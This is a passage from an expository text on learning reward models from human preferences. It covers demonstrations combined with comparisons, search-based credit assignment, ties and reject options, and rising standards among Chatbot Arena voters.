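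where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying every $r$ and every $s$ by the same positive number leaves this unchanged. A reward model trained on comparisons alone can therefore report large disagreement or small disagreement without fitting the data any better or worse.

#### Sources that improve

A single coefficient also assumes that a source stays equally reliable over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a source that is still learning, such as a person discovering which films they like. It examines what an observer can infer from the person's choices without seeing their rewards.

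An observer who assumes only that the learner's average loss per step shrinks to zero can find the best action by guessing that it is the learner's most recent one. The observer's total loss is then at most 1 more than the learner's. But no method is guaranteed to recover the rewards themselves under this assumption, and the total error in estimating them can grow in proportion to time. For example, a viewer who settles on thrillers has shown that thrillers are their favourite, but perhaps not whether comedies were a close second.

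An observer can estimate the rewards from a learner's behaviour if the learner chooses noisily with a known $\beta$, the learner's own reward estimates converge to the truth, and the observer knows the sum of the rewards. The observer converts the frequency of each action into a reward, and the average error shrinks over time. The observer needs the sum because the frequencies determine only the differences between rewards. An agent that generates its own trajectories during preference training is a learner of this kind, but its later behaviour deserves more trust than its early behaviour only if its training is working.

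### A few demonstrations and many comparisons

A small number of true demonstrations can supply what comparisons lack, without treating preferred trajectories as demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues tried this combination on Atari games in 2018. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that adding demonstrations to preferences typically gave much better results than using either alone. The policy first learned to imitate the demonstrations and was then refined using preferences.

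Li and colleagues instead fit one reward to both kinds of data at once:

$$\max_r \;\; w\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\big[\log \pi_r(\tau)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\big[\log\sigma\big(R(\tau^+) - R(\tau^-)\big)\big].$$

Here $\pi_r$ is the best policy for the reward $r$, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point, and $w$ is the weight of the demonstrations. Demonstrations and preference pairs therefore keep separate choice sets. Training alternates between improving the policy and updating the reward. Each demonstration raises the reward of what the demonstrator did and lowers the reward of what the current policy does. Each preference pair raises the reward of the preferred trajectory relative to the other.

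Li and colleagues compare the joint method with RLHF that begins with supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations, for a fixed list of possible responses. RLHF in effect adds two rewards, one implied by the demonstrations and one learned from the comparisons. The joint method averages the two corresponding policies, giving more weight to the larger data set. Suppose there are two responses, and the first makes up 80% of the demonstrations and wins 80% of the comparisons. The joint method gives the first response 80% of the time. RLHF with a penalty weight of 1 multiplies the two odds of 4 to 1 and gives it 94% of the time.

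Li and colleagues argue that averaging is more robust when one data set is small and therefore noisy. But if the demonstrators made mistakes, the joint method would reproduce some of them, so the sharper RLHF policy could still be better. The joint method still assumes that the demonstrations come from a noisy expert.

In tests with Pythia models of 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the "demonstrations" were 10,000 chosen responses from Anthropic's preference data. Each had been preferred over another response, but nobody had written them as examples of good answers. The joint method beat RLHF at every model size, as scored by a separate reward model, and stayed closer to its starting policy. This shows that preferred responses can work as demonstrations when comparisons correct the result, but not that they were expert behaviour.

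A larger test, closer to the intended use, combined 208,000 conversations from a separate data set with 61,100 preference pairs to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The joint method did better than RLHF on a suite of six benchmarks. The reward model also improved on a standard test for reward models, most of all on reasoning. In simulated robot control, the joint method improved a policy that had started by imitating good demonstrations, whereas RLHF did not.

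*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* similarly separates demonstrations from preferences, though it trains a policy directly. It treats a driver's corrections as demonstrations in the states where the driver made them, and copies them to predicted future states only as preferences. The paper proves a bound on the policy's shortfall with two opposing terms, because copying a correction further ahead covers more of the risky states but makes the labels less accurate.

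#### Using a demonstration to find the steps that matter

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use demonstrations for another purpose. A label on a whole segment doesn't reveal which steps decided it, and they found that rewards fitted in the usual way were almost flat within a segment. Their method, search-based preference weighting (SPW), works in three steps:

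1. For each step of a labelled segment, find the most similar state and action in the demonstrations, and record the distance $d_t$.
2. Turn the distances into weights that add up to 1 within the segment: $w_t \propto \exp(-d_t/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is a constant that controls how sharply the weights differ.
3. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to the weighted sums $\sum_t w_t\,r(s_t,a_t)$.

Gao and colleagues tested SPW on eight simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, with a single demonstration from a trained policy and 100 or 200 preference labels. These are average success rates over the eight tasks:

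| Method | 100 labels | 200 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 45% | 42% |
| LiRE, which learns from ranked lists | 54% | 56% |
| SPW | 62% | 69% |

With 100 labels, the largest gain came on a box-closing task, where the ordinary reward model succeeded less than 2% of the time and SPW 47%. With 200 labels, it came on a sweeping task, where the success rates were 23% and 75%. On a handle-pulling task, LiRE did better than SPW with both numbers of labels. Results often varied by 10 to 15 points between the five runs of each experiment. Unlike SPW, the other methods in the table had no demonstration to learn from, so some of the gain may come from the extra data.

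SPW does not assume that preferred segments are expert behaviour, because it weights preferred and rejected segments in the same way. Its weak point is probably how it handles mistakes. Suppose the first nine steps of a segment match the demonstration exactly and the tenth is a mistake at a distance of 2 from it. With $\tau = 1$, the mistake gets a weight of 1.5% and every other step about 11%. If the segment lost because of the mistake, the step that explains the label has the least influence on training.

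### Is the better one good enough?

Judges could also say whether a trajectory is acceptable, which is closer to what the expert assumption takes for granted. Ties don't provide this information, because a tie means that two trajectories are about equally good, and both could be terrible. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) extends the Bradley–Terry model to give ties their own probability and reports benefits, although no real preference data with human-labelled ties were available for the tests.

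Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let the judge reject everything. The option to reject has a fixed score of 0, and the probability of choosing response $i$ becomes

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp R(\tau_i)}{1 + \sum_j \exp R(\tau_j)}.$$

The reward is now the log-odds that the judge would accept the response. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, it cannot be shifted by an arbitrary constant, and a positive value means the response is acceptable. The standard for acceptance can differ between prompts, since a factual question may call for a stricter one than a request for a poem.

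Earlier, a judge chose the march across the rug (a return of 1) over the motionless robot (0) 73% of the time. If the judge's bar is a return of 3, the two runs score −2 and −3 relative to it. The judge rejects both 84% of the time, picks the march 11% of the time and picks the motionless robot 4% of the time. The judge still favours the march over the motionless robot by the same odds, but the data now also show that neither is good.

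Some data sets already contain this information. Rho and Lee point out that the public data set HelpSteer2-Preference had a label for pairs in which neither response was valid, but its creators discarded those pairs. Rho and Lee advise against balancing the data by removing rejections, because that would shift the zero point. Frequent rejections are a sign that the model writing the responses needs to improve.

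The small experiment used simulated judges. A 270-million-parameter model generated film reviews, a sentiment classifier labelled those that were positive enough as acceptable, and random noise simulated human inconsistency. With best-of-$n$ sampling, average quality rose with the number of candidates. But the number of unacceptable reviews that the reward model scored as acceptable also rose, from 104 in 1,000 prompts with one candidate to 210 with 32, because more candidates give the reward model more chances to overrate a bad one.

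Rho and Lee therefore raised the acceptance threshold with the number of candidates and let the system decline to answer. They set the threshold $t_N$ so that $F(t_N)^N = F(0)$, where $F(t)$ is the share of scores at or below $t$ on prompts the model finds hard. If 80% of single responses to such prompts score below zero, the best of 32 has to beat 99.3% of the scores. With two batches of 16 candidates, this reduced the errors from 210 to 63, while average true quality fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. Both versions used the same reward model, so the improvement came from the stricter threshold and the option to decline. The reject label contributed the zero point, which such a threshold needs to be meaningful.

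Fang and colleagues ask for a little more feedback: whether each response passes a low bar and whether it passes a high one. With bars at 0 and 2, a response that passes the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 16% of the time has an average quality of 1 and a spread of 1. A response that passes them 69% and 31% of the time also averages 1, but has a spread of 2. Comparing the two responses directly would give an even split, which would not show that people disagree more about the second. Fang and colleagues prove that two bars are enough to determine both the average and the spread. On four data sets where judges often disagreed, they report consistent improvements in reward models and in the policies trained on them.

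In those experiments, however, the labels came from other reward models or from language-model judges, and the bars were set at fixed positions in the ranking of scores, so a fixed share of responses passes the high bar in any data set, even if all the responses are bad. The bars therefore fix the scale of the reward but don't show whether any response is acceptable. That would require a standard from outside the data.

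#### Standards that move

People's standards may also change over time. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. Visitors can vote for either answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The study used only pairs of models whose versions never changed.

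Visitors became harder to please. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1% over the period. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, the share went from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it increased in every pair. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

Chen and colleagues checked several other explanations. The rise appeared among voters they could follow over time, and voters who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. The rise also held within each major language and after controlling for prompt difficulty. The most likely cause is that better models raised people's expectations, although the researchers identified voters by network address, which tracks individuals imperfectly.

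For a reward with a zero point, this drift is large. Under Rho and Lee's model, a rise in rejections from 15.5% to 23.3% means that the reward of every unchanged response fell by about half a unit. A reward fitted to labels from both years would mix two standards, and a response near the threshold could count as acceptable or not depending on when someone judged it. Pairwise labels avoid most of this problem because the judge sees both responses under the same standard.

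The drift can be corrected because it was much the same for every model. When Chen and colleagues used other models' pairs to estimate each month's change and subtracted it, the average rise for frequently judged models fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer who collects "both are bad" labels could do something similar by including the same few pairs of responses in every batch and measuring how their rejection rate changes.
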